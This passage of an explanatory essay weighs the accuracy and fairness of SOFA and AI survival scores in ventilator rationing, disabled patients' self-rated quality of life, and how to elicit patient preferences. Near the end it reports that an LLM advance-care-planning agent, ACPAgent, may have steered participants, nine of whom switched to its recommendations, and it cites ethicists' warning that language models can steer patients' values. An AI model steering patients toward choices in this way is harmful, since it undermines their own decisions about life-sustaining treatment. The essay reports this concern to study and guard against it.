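The figures for AI in emergency departments are higher. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of adults in which models predicted critical illness or deterioration, and found an AUC of 0.874. The studies differed so much that the AUC in a similar study elsewhere could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared an AI model with another method on the same patients, the AI model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

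These emergency department results do not show that AI would predict deaths in intensive care better than SOFA, because emergency departments see many people with minor problems who are easy to tell apart from the critically ill. The predictions also serve a different purpose, since a high predicted risk moves a patient forward in the emergency department queue but back under a rationing rule.

A high AUC also does not show whether a score is useful at a particular cut-off, because the AUC depends only on how the score ranks patients. If developers reduced everyone's predicted survival by a third, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the invented patient's predicted survival would fall from 60% to 40%. A rule that required a 50% chance of survival would then exclude her.

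The number of false alarms matters too, and it depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emergency patients are critically ill, and that at the chosen cut-off a model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It finds 160 critically ill patients and misses 40, but it also flags 1,960 others, so only about one flagged patient in 13 is critically ill. In an emergency department, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination. If the flag predicted death and a hospital used it to refuse ventilators, a false alarm would mean refusing a ventilator to someone who could have lived.

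Ashour and colleagues estimated that, per 10,000 visits, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. They based these numbers on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set the cut-off, not on counts of patients. They also found that many of the studies they reviewed reported too little about calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, which a cut-off depends on.

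### Right on average and wrong for a group

A survival model is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the patients it gives a 60% chance of survival do survive. A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a minority. If it predicts 60% survival for 1,000 patients, about 600 may survive even though the prediction is far off for the 100 who have a long-standing disability.

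| Group | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled patients | 100 | 60% | 75 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 60% | 525 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 60% |

The bottom row looks perfect. But if a hospital short of ventilators admits only patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 65%, it excludes all 1,000, including the disabled patients, whose real chance is 75%. If the disabled patients could survive only with ventilation, 75 of them die who would have lived. The hospital might meanwhile admit others whose chance is correctly predicted at 66%, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Lowering the cut-off to 60% would admit all 1,000, but the model would still not show who had the better chance.

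Prediction errors are hard to detect in a small group. If a hospital had treated only 20 patients with muscular dystrophy and pneumonia and 15 had survived, the survival rate would again be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 89%, so the hospital could not rule out 60%. With 75 survivors out of 100, the interval narrows to about 66% to 82%, which indicates that 60% is too low. Few hospitals will ever see 100 such patients, so a developer who reports "no significant difference" for disabled patients may have had too few of them to detect one.

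Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested SOFA-2 on 64,015 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital. At a score of 10, 19.3% of patients aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over. The score was also worse at ranking older patients by risk of death, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.85 for the youngest group. A single table converting SOFA-2 points into a risk of death for all ages would therefore overstate the risk for younger patients.

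### Does the same SOFA score mean the same risk for Black and white patients?

Several large studies have tested SOFA by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, calculated scores for 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and compared them with deaths in hospital. Black and white patients had the same median score, 4, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. Among patients with scores below 6, who would get first priority under the Pennsylvania protocol, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died.

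Miller and colleagues then found that they would have to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to equalise the odds of death among those who qualified for treatment. By that measure, during a severe shortage, the protocol would have wrongly denied first priority in 2,601 of the 16,688 stays by Black patients (15.6%).

The kidney component explains part of the gap. Creatinine is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well, and at equal kidney scores Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. The Black patients were also nearly eight years younger on average, though a smaller gap remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. The gap also varied by score, so a flat two-point correction is probably too simple. At scores of 9 to 11, before any adjustment, 26.2% of Black patients and 23.8% of white patients died, a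 difference that could be due to chance.

Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, studied how high the scores were, which is a separate question from how accurate they were. Among 2,320 patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, while Hispanic patients did not have higher odds. Black patients would therefore be more likely than white patients to lose priority under a SOFA rule. This does not mean the scores were wrong, because the Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived.

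Other studies disagree about SOFA's accuracy across racial groups. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) describes two of them. Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA again overestimated Black patients' risk of death, while Gershengorn and colleagues found consistent accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. For SOFA-2, Ellen and colleagues found AUCs from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, with no significant difference from white patients and similar calibration. This is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, where 14.3% of patients had no recorded race. Those patients died at almost twice the overall rate. Until someone repeats the test across many hospitals, Miller and colleagues' finding is a good reason to check SOFA-2 locally before using it to rank patients.

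### Deaths that the prediction helps to cause

A training record may show that a patient died but not that doctors had withdrawn treatment. Suppose a hospital ventilates 100 patients like the invented one, 75 of whom would survive with full treatment. Doctors expect a poor outcome for 20 of them and withdraw the ventilator early, and all 20 die. Of the other 80, 60 (75%) survive. The records show 60 survivors out of 100, so a model fitted to these records predicts a 60% chance of survival.

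If doctors treat that 60% as a reason to withdraw ventilation from similar patients in future, more of those patients will die and the prediction will seem to have been right, which makes it self-fulfilling. An ordinary calibration test cannot detect this, because the model predicts 60% survival and 60% survive. Doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, so perhaps few of the 20 would have lived. The true figure is somewhere between 60% and 75%, but the records alone are not enough to determine where.

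Some of these deaths also follow a patient's own refusal of treatment. If the hospital had switched off Ms B's ventilator when she first asked, a database might have recorded only that a ventilated patient had died. A model trained on many such records would predict lower survival for similar patients, including those who want to live, partly because earlier patients had chosen to stop treatment.

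Studies of SOFA deal with this problem unevenly. Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis using only patients with no treatment limits, and the racial gap persisted. Ellen and colleagues did not account for withdrawal of treatment, which they acknowledge could have affected some groups more than others. Lobo and colleagues caution that cultural differences in end-of-life decisions may affect SOFA-2's calibration. A DNACPR notice, a UK instruction not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation, can limit treatment less visibly. It should not affect any other treatment, but Summers and Suntharalingam cite pre-pandemic evidence that it sometimes did.

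If developers left out every patient whose treatment doctors limited, the remaining patients would be healthier than average and the model would overestimate survival. It is better to record when and why treatment stopped, and to report the model's results with and without these patients.

### From a group to one patient

Clinicians cannot tell from a 60% survival prediction, even a perfectly calibrated one, whether the invented patient will be among the six in ten who survive. Summers and Suntharalingam make the same point about SOFA, which cannot identify the 20% of patients who will live when it predicts 80% mortality.

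There is also no single correct group to put her in. In the example of the 1,000 patients, 60% is accurate if the model has no further information about the patient, and 75% is accurate once it includes the disability. Her specialist might know that she recovered quickly from two earlier pneumonias, or that her breathing had been getting worse all year, and either fact would change the estimate again. These facts may not be recorded in a form that software can read. This is a reason to ask the specialist, but not to assume that any doctor's hunch is more accurate than the model.

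The same uncertainty limits what a ranking can achieve. The invented patient has a 60% chance of surviving with the last bed, and the second patient has a 50% chance. If both figures are correct, the two outcomes are independent, and whoever does not get the bed dies, there is a 30% chance that whichever patient got the bed would survive and a 20% chance that neither would survive even with it. In those cases the choice does not affect how many people live. There is a 30% chance that only she would survive with the bed and a 20% chance that only he would. So when the choice does matter, ranking by survival picks the patient who would survive only three times in five. Over many decisions this saves more lives than a coin toss, but it is weak evidence that one of these two people has the stronger claim.

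Predictions also improve as the illness develops. Ranzani and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.87 when they averaged each patient's daily SOFA-2 scores across the stay, compared with 0.79 when they used only the first day's score. Some of that gain comes from scores taken close to death, when the outcome was already becoming obvious. Still, a forecast made before intubation is based on the least information about how the patient responds to treatment.

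Finally, the outcome a score predicts may not be the one she cares about. SOFA-2's developers tested it against death in intensive care, so a patient who left the unit alive and died on the ward a week later counted as a survivor. The score doesn't estimate whether she would go home, or whether she would need the ventilator by day as well as by night.

### Questions to ask before using a score

1. What does it predict, and by when? Death in intensive care, death in hospital, admission and a nurse's triage level are all different outcomes.
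2. Whose records did the developers use? Ask how many patients shared this patient's age and disability, as well as how many there were in total.
3. What would this patient score on an ordinary day? Working this out shows how many points come from a long-standing condition. For someone who never speaks, it may be 2 SOFA points before any illness.
4. How closely do predicted and actual survival agree near the proposed cut-off, both overall and for disabled patients? Ask for the confidence intervals too.
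5. Of every 100 patients whom the cut-off would exclude, how many would have survived with treatment?
6. What happens when a test result is missing? SOFA-2 normally counts it as healthy on the first day, and 58% of the admissions that Ellen and colleagues studied had missing data for the liver.
7. How did the developers treat deaths that followed a withdrawal of treatment or a patient's refusal?
8. Has anyone tested this version at this hospital, on recent patients and for this purpose? A good result in emergency triage is not evidence that a model can safely decide who goes without a ventilator.

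## How patients rate their own lives, and how others rate them

The invented patient rates her life at 0.90, while members of the public who judged a description of her health put it at 0.40. Many people with serious illnesses and disabilities rate their lives highly, and outsiders regularly expect much lower ratings. Her rating is therefore not unusual, though her doctors might suspect that she is pretending to be happier than she is.

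### The disability paradox

*The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) gave this gap its usual name. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. This small majority seemed paradoxical only because most outside observers thought such lives undesirable. Pain and fatigue were common among the people who gave low ratings, according to *The silver linings of Parkinson’s disease*, a later article that discusses the interviews.

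In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) asked 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury, and compared their answers with those of 128 people who had survived an injury high in the spinal cord.

| | Emergency staff, imagining the injury | People living with it |
|---|---|---|
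| Glad to be alive | 18% | 92% |
| Average or better quality of life | 17% | 86% |

Forty-one percent of the staff thought that attempts to resuscitate people with such injuries were too aggressive, and 28% thought that future quality of life should influence which treatments a patient receives. Gerhart and Corbet later reported that only 22% would want every intervention needed to keep themselves alive.

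The 128 had all survived, and people who died might have answered differently. But missing people are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lowering 92% to 18% would require about four missing people who were not glad to be alive for each of the 128.

The best recent evidence about doctors comes from *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 714 US physicians in seven specialties with a 61% response rate. In the survey, 82.4% of physicians rated the quality of life of people with significant disability as a little or a lot worse than that of other people. Physicians who had a disability or a disabled relative gave this answer about as often as the rest (84.0% versus 81.7%).

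*Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (2025) summarises disabled people's own ratings as equal to other people's or slightly lower, so "a little worse" may be correct on average, and the 82.4% of physicians aren't necessarily all mistaken. A physician can also believe that disabled people's lives are a little worse and still think a disabled patient's life well worth saving. The survey had no questions about how these beliefs affect treatment, and intensive care wasn't among its seven specialties.

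Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke. Many people with it communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part and analysed the answers of 65, half of whom had lived with the syndrome for eight years or more. Each person rated their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their life, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven (72%) rated it 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Bruno and colleagues call the first group happy, which overstates the well-being of anyone who answered 0, the midpoint of the scale.

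Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies, including this one, and found that most patients' ratings were close to the norms for each questionnaire. Carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' well-being lower than the patients did. However, five of the studies had 15 or fewer participants.

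### Wanting more time in a poor state of health

A time trade-off measures how much life a patient would give up for better health, not how she describes her life. *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) reports time trade-offs for 414 patients at four US academic medical centres. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, which gives a weight of 0.81. Of these patients, 68.6% would give up at most one month of the year. The invented patient's weight of 0.90 means giving up 1.2 months, which would not have been unusual in this group.

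Yet only 30.7% of these patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. The correlation between that rating and the time trade-off was 0.28, so each accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Many patients therefore rated their quality of life modestly but still wanted to keep nearly all their remaining time. An AI advisor that took a rating of "fair" as a sign that a patient didn't much want to live would misjudge these patients.

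Tsevat and colleagues also asked the patients' surrogates to guess the answers. The guesses were only 0.05 too low on average, but one surrogate in five guessed at least 0.25 too low, or three months of the year. *Health values of the seriously ill*, an earlier study of 1,438 hospital patients expected to have about an even chance of living six months, reported a lower average weight of 0.73. That is still far above what many outsiders might expect for people so close to death.

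### Low ratings and missing answers

Averages hide the people who rate their lives very low. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues, 25 patients (6.0%) would have traded a year in their current health for two weeks or less in excellent health. A 2025 survey of physically disabled people in Saudi Arabia, *Moving toward wellbeing*, classed 45% of ratings as good or very good and 25% as poor or very poor. Scores were lowest for people's surroundings, below those for psychological state and relationships. Money may also affect ratings. *Health systems and quality of life* (2025) found that 64% of South Africans with spinal cord injury who had private health insurance were satisfied with their quality of life, compared with 52% of those who relied on public care.

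Becoming disabled often makes people less happy, at least at first. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which well-being fell after people became disabled and, for some, stayed lower in the long term. *The quality of life experienced by persons with spinal cord injury* (2026) cites several studies in which such injuries reduced average life satisfaction. In Bruno and colleagues' survey of people with locked-in syndrome, those who had lived with it for less time were more likely to be unhappy.

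Some patients think certain conditions would be worse than death. Emily Rubin and two colleagues asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various conditions with being dead, as Rubin explains in CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, many rated bowel and bladder incontinence (68.9%), needing a breathing tube to live (67.2%) and needing round-the-clock care (53.9%) as equal to or worse than death. More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair somewhat or much better than death. Catherine Auriemma's team interviewed 29 older people with serious illnesses about such conditions, and the usual reasons for considering them worse than death were being a burden on loved ones and losing the ability to connect with other people, according to a podcast from SAGE Palliative Medicine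 (2022).

The ratings may also be too high because unhappy people may be less likely to answer. Bruno and colleagues had usable answers from only 65 of the 168 people they invited, and 72% of those 65 were happy. Among everyone invited, the share would be 28% if all the others were unhappy and 89% if they were all happy. Neither extreme is likely, but people who skipped the well-being questions had more pain than those who answered, which suggests that 72% is too high. Respondents also needed a helper to record their answers, and may not have wanted to tell that person they were miserable.

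Deaths can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 people become locked in, 50 of them happy and 50 unhappy, and nobody's happiness ever changes. If 10 of the happy people and 30 of the unhappy people die over the next few years, 40 of the 60 survivors (67%) are happy. A researcher who compared new patients with long-term ones would see the share who are happy rise from 50% to 67%, although nobody had adapted. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their result. Following the same people for years could help settle this, but such studies also lose participants. A French study in Yoshiki and colleagues' review began with 67 locked-in patients and had 39 left after six years.

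All of these surveys leave out people who cannot answer questions. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility* (2026) reviews research on people with profound intellectual disabilities and points out that the World Health Organization's standard quality-of-life questionnaire gives no guidance for people who cannot answer. High ratings from people with spinal cord injuries are not evidence about how those who cannot answer experience their lives.

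### Why patients and outsiders disagree

One explanation is that outsiders think mainly about what a disabled person has lost. People who imagine using a wheelchair think of stairs and forget that they would still spend most of the day on friends, work, meals and television. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. The questionnaire behind the 0.40 probably encourages the illusion, because it describes the invented patient only by her problems.

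Outsiders may also underestimate how much people adapt. Patients learn new ways of doing things and come to care more about what they can still do. When Tsevat and colleagues asked the surviving patients again after a year, they were willing to give up slightly less time than before, a difference of 0.04 on the same scale. In an earlier study by the same group, people with HIV or AIDS gave stable answers even as the disease progressed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*.

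A more sceptical explanation is that patients use the scale differently. An 85-year-old who calls her health "good" may mean good for 85. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that people compare themselves with others of their age, but cites research suggesting this cannot be the main reason for the gap. The time trade-offs support that view, since a patient who would give up only one month in twelve is answering in months, which mean the same to everyone. Bruno and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having people compare their lives with their own best and worst times instead of with other patients.

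Patients and the public generally give similar values to hypothetical health states, which suggests that patients don't simply value health differently from everyone else. Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, describe a 2010 meta-analysis of 30 studies in which the two groups gave similar time trade-off values to hypothetical states, while patients gave higher values to their own. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* reports that patients' time trade-off values for hypothetical states were lower than the public's, but it also reports higher values from patients for their own health. Carlisle and colleagues' own results are a partial exception. They showed the same ten descriptions of thyroid cancer to 72 survivors and 70 members of the public, and the survivors' values were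 higher, but only by 0.044, or about five months in ten years.

The large gaps therefore seem to appear when a patient judges the life she has while an outsider judges a description of it. She knows what the description leaves out, such as who visits her, what she does all day and how well she has adapted. This favors the first two explanations over rescaling, though it doesn't show how much each of them contributes.

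Patients may also understand the question differently. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive paralysing disease ALS, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's view that people weigh the good in their lives against the bad. Its participants treated their disabilities as facts of life, and answered questions about quality of life by naming the good things they still experienced. If patients answer this way, a high rating shows that a patient's life contains things she values, but a doctor would have to ask separately about pain or fear.

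### Has she just lowered her sights?

Some philosophers would accept that the invented patient is satisfied and still doubt that her life is as good as she thinks. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have without realising why. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what is possible, which he finds much less suspect.

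Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought that deprived people can learn to expect so little that their satisfaction is a bad guide to how they are doing, so he did not conclude that the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), concluded that governments should secure certain capabilities, including bodily health and freedom of movement, for everyone, even people who have learned not to miss them.

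A doctor could use this argument to say that the invented patient has stopped wanting to walk because she cannot, so her 0.90 measures her life against aims that her disability has already reduced. The public's 0.40 would then be the more objective figure. Researchers sometimes reason similarly. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with the condition rated their lives higher than their carers did, and suggested that these adults may have too little experience to compare their lives with. But the carers have never lived with Down syndrome, so their experience is limited too. Inexperience also cannot explain the answers of Bruno and colleagues' locked-in patients, most of whom could compare their present lives with the decades before they developed locked-in syndrome.

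Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), objects that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone adjusts to their circumstances, so adjusting is not a fault in itself. It is suspicious only if the circumstances are bad, and the dispute is about whether disability is bad for the people who live with it. A critic who dismisses disabled people's testimony because disability is bad cannot then use the lack of credible testimony as evidence that it is bad. The critic's reasoning would also allow a majority that considered being gay a misfortune to dismiss every gay person who was glad to be gay. Barnes connects such dismissals with what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which listeners believe someone less than they should because of prejudice about their group.

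Even if we accept Barnes's reply, some patients' accounts may be unreliable. A patient may be depressed, or may be answering through a carer she is afraid to upset. Either would be a reason to doubt her answer, and a doctor can look into it, but her disability alone is not a reason for doubt. Taking testimony seriously also means believing disabled people who report that their lives are bad.

Even if the adaptive-preference argument succeeded, it would not support the 0.40. It might show that the invented patient would be better off if she could walk, but her 0.90 already allows for that, because she would give up a tenth of her remaining life to be rid of her disability. Whether her life is worth living is a separate question, as *Disability, discrimination and death* points out about patients with cerebral palsy. Sen and Nussbaum used the argument to show that deprived people are entitled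 to more than they ask for. If the invented patient expects too little, that could be a reason to offer her a better wheelchair or more help at home, but it would not be a good reason to refuse her a ventilator.

### Asking without assuming the answer

These findings give doctors a strong reason to ask the patient herself. Outsiders' guesses are often badly wrong, and even surrogates who are about right on average can be far off about one person. Replacing the public's 0.40 with an average from patients would not be enough. An advisor that gave every very old patient the 0.81 that Tsevat and colleagues found would be wrong about the 6% who would trade almost all of their time for better health, and it would still replace the patient's own answer with strangers' answers.

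Asking patients about their quality of life can do harm if it becomes a test for treatment. Iezzoni and colleagues argue that it is unethical to make disabled patients prove their quality of life to get fair treatment when nobody asks this of other patients. A hospital can avoid this by asking every seriously ill patient what they would accept or refuse, and by not making treatment depend on how well they defend their lives.

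Doctors also can't infer from a high rating that a patient wants treatment. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, 58% of the locked-in patients did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Only about half of those classed as happy wanted it, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Yoshiki and colleagues found that between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

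The invented patient uses a wheelchair and sleeps with a ventilator, but she does not know what it would be like to depend on a ventilator all day. When she imagines it, she may make the same mistakes that outsiders make about her present life. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) quotes a similar warning from Rubin's team that patients may underestimate how well they would adapt. Her doctors should therefore tell her how people who live that way rate their lives, including those who are unhappy, and if possible let her talk to one of them.

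Bruno and colleagues propose that newly locked-in patients who ask to die should wait until their well-being has settled, which may take a year. That may be a reasonable safeguard for euthanasia requests. But a doctor who kept a competent patient on a ventilator against her will for a year, hoping she would adapt, would be doing what the High Court found unlawful in Ms B's case. The doctor can tell her that many people come to feel differently and ask her to consider waiting, but she may still refuse.

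## Obtaining the patient's account, including when the patient cannot speak

The invented patient can still speak, but her doctors may have only a few hours before they sedate her for the tube. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked decision-making capacity when an important decision was due. Doctors therefore have to start the conversation early. They also have to follow an order, because a mistake at one step can make the answers at the next unreliable.

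### Capacity and communication

The doctor first checks that the patient can make this particular decision. The patient should be able to say in her own words that she has pneumonia, that the tube may save her, and that she may die with or without it. She should also be able to explain how these facts affect her choice. She doesn't have to pass a memory test or agree with the doctor. Doctors often mistakenly question capacity only after a refusal, or infer incapacity from a diagnosis or slurred speech.

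The opposite mistake is to accept a nod from a confused patient. Infection, low oxygen and a build-up of carbon dioxide can cause confusion that comes and goes, so a patient who cannot decide at eight in the morning may be able to by noon.

Her mask muffles her voice, so she may need a letter board, an eye-tracking device or an agreed signal for yes and no. Other patients need hearing aids, or an interpreter who is not a relative. Breathless people may nod just to end a conversation, so clinicians can check by asking "Do you want the tube?" and later "Would you rather we didn't use it?" If the patient answers yes to both, the signal is unreliable. If she is awake after intubation, she may still be able to answer this way.

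### Prognosis first, then goals, then treatments

She also needs to know what to expect with the tube, including how uncertain the 60% estimate is for someone with her disability. She should hear what would happen without the tube and how staff would keep her comfortable.

Patients who lack this information may base their decision on a false belief. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated survival after cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) were more likely to want it. A survey cannot show that overestimating survival made them want CPR, but a doctor can at least correct the overestimate.

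The next questions are about her goals. What makes a good day? What is she most afraid of? What would she go through for more time, and is there a condition in which she would not want doctors to keep her alive? Questions about particular treatments come last, because the answers depend on the outcome. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. In their current health, 63.3% would want CPR, but 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity with little hope of regaining it. It is consistent to want a treatment that could restore your present life and refuse one that could not, although the paper describes such answers as inconsistent.

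In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) observed five group consultations at a Taiwanese hospital that helps people plan for future illness. Staff ask about values first, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a choice suits the person. A social worker recalled a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose every treatment. The patient's relatives were shocked. When they asked questions afterwards, they learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient quickly changed the decision. The social worker told this story to show why values matter, but the relatives may also have talked a quiet patient out of treatment. A private conversation with the patient would have been the best way to find out.

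### Pressure and depression

Part of the conversation should therefore take place without the family. Some patients refuse treatment to spare their relatives, who may not want to be spared. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* reports a survey of 218 Japanese patients with breast cancer and their relatives. Not being a burden was a priority for 75.2% of patients but only 58.6% of relatives. If the invented patient gives this reason, her doctor can offer to help her ask her family whether they want to be spared. Hospital staff can also put pressure on her, for example by mentioning a bed shortage.

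Depression can make it hard to imagine that anything will improve. The doctor can ask the patient about hopelessness and earlier episodes of depression, and whether she felt the same way about treatment when she was not depressed. Staff can easily overlook depression in a disabled patient if they think anyone in her position would be sad, or diagnose it only because they can't understand her refusal. A depressed patient may still have capacity, and if she does, her refusal stands. If depression prevents her from weighing the decision, her doctors may have to treat the pneumonia first and ask her again later, because antidepressants usually take weeks to work and the pneumonia can't be left untreated that long.

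### Recording the answer and asking again

Even when a patient states a preference clearly, the medical record may not reflect it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry has called for a standard record of patients' wishes. A useful record covers outcomes and reasons as well as treatments, as in this invented example.

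| Entry | What the doctor writes |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 14:20 today, through her mask, partly without family present |
| Capacity | Explained the choice and its risks in her own words |
| Information given | About 6 in 10 survive with the tube, and some are weaker afterwards |
| What matters to her | Living at home and talking with friends |
| Would accept | The tube, weeks in intensive care and more help at home |
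| Unsure about | Needing a ventilator day and night, but would try it for some months |
| Would refuse | Staying on a ventilator if doctors expect that she will never communicate again |
| Surrogate | Her sister |
| Ask again | When she wakes, or if her outlook changes |

Software that stores this record should distinguish "nobody asked" from "the patient had no view". Otherwise, a clinician who finds a blank may assume the patient agreed to the usual treatment.

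The last entry matters because people change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. The very old patients whom Tsevat and colleagues studied barely changed on average over a year, though individual patients may have changed in opposite directions, which the average would not show.

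Doctors should ask the patient again after any event that changes her prospects or how she experiences them, such as waking from sedation or spending a week on daytime ventilation. They should not keep asking until she gives the answer they prefer. If her answer changes because the facts have changed, the newer one should count, but if it changes within hours for no obvious reason, doctors need to find out why.

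### Software that helps people say what they want

Much of this conversation can happen months before an emergency. In advance care planning, people work out what they would want if they became too ill to decide. Hsu and colleagues built PreCare, a website for this purpose with three assistants based on GPT-4o, a language model since replaced by newer ones. The first asks users about their values and follows up when an answer is vague. The second answers medical questions from material that physicians have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each choice, including the cost and the work for carers.

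Twelve people tried the site with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who preferred them runs from about 65% to 99%. This preference is weak evidence that the assistants improved people's decisions, and the study did not follow participants to see whether they stood by their choices when ill.

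Without the assistants, one participant would probably have accepted every treatment, but decided to refuse them all after learning that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. That is a good reason to reconsider CPR, but the participant may have drawn too broad a conclusion, because the Taiwanese form also covers ventilators and antibiotics for severe infections, which have different chances of success.

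In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged 40 or over attended four workshops in Singapore, where they described their values to ACPAgent, a system that uses a language model. They then decided whether they would want CPR in five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. After each choice, ACPAgent gave its own recommendation with reasons, and participants could correct it before the next round.

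Participants said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so ACPAgent matched only 56 of their original choices (74.7%). The decisions listed by Sim and colleagues show that giving everyone the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53 (70.7%), though this would have required already knowing the results. Fifteen participants are too few to tell whether ACPAgent's three extra matches were due to chance. Most participants were well educated, and none was making the decision in an emergency.

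ACPAgent and a participant disagreed 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant switched to its recommendation. These reversals may be more informative than the agreement rate. Perhaps ACPAgent's reasons led participants to reconsider, or perhaps they deferred to a fluent argument. The reversals are visible only because participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise, ACPAgent's influence would have looked like agreement.

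The ethicists Jemima Allen, Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson have warned that a language model may steer patients toward certain values. It could do this without recommending anything, by mentioning some outcomes first or challenging some answers. "How would you feel about depending on a machine?" is a leading question for most people, and an odd one for the invented patient, who already sleeps with a ventilator every night.

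PreCare's designers tried to prevent steering by restricting the first assistant to feedback and follow-up questions, and by having physicians and social workers check that the information did not favor any choice. Developers can also have patients answer before the software comments, and make it question patients who accept treatment as closely as those who refuse it. A clinician should be able to read the transcript, and should confirm the answer with the patient. These tools are also too slow for an emergency, such as when a patient is struggling to breathe. In a separate test, users spent an average of 40 minutes on PreCare.

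### Directives and surrogates

If the patient loses capacity, her doctors should look for an advance directive, a document in which she has said what treatment she would want or refuse, or who should decide for her. Most people never write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. Suppose the invented patient wrote "no ventilators" at 30, before she began using one at night. She might have been refusing a tube for a few weeks or a machine for the rest of her life, and she may have changed her mind since. The document alone does not settle this, but her sister might know what she meant.

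The best-known figure for how well surrogates predict patients' wishes comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the review combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

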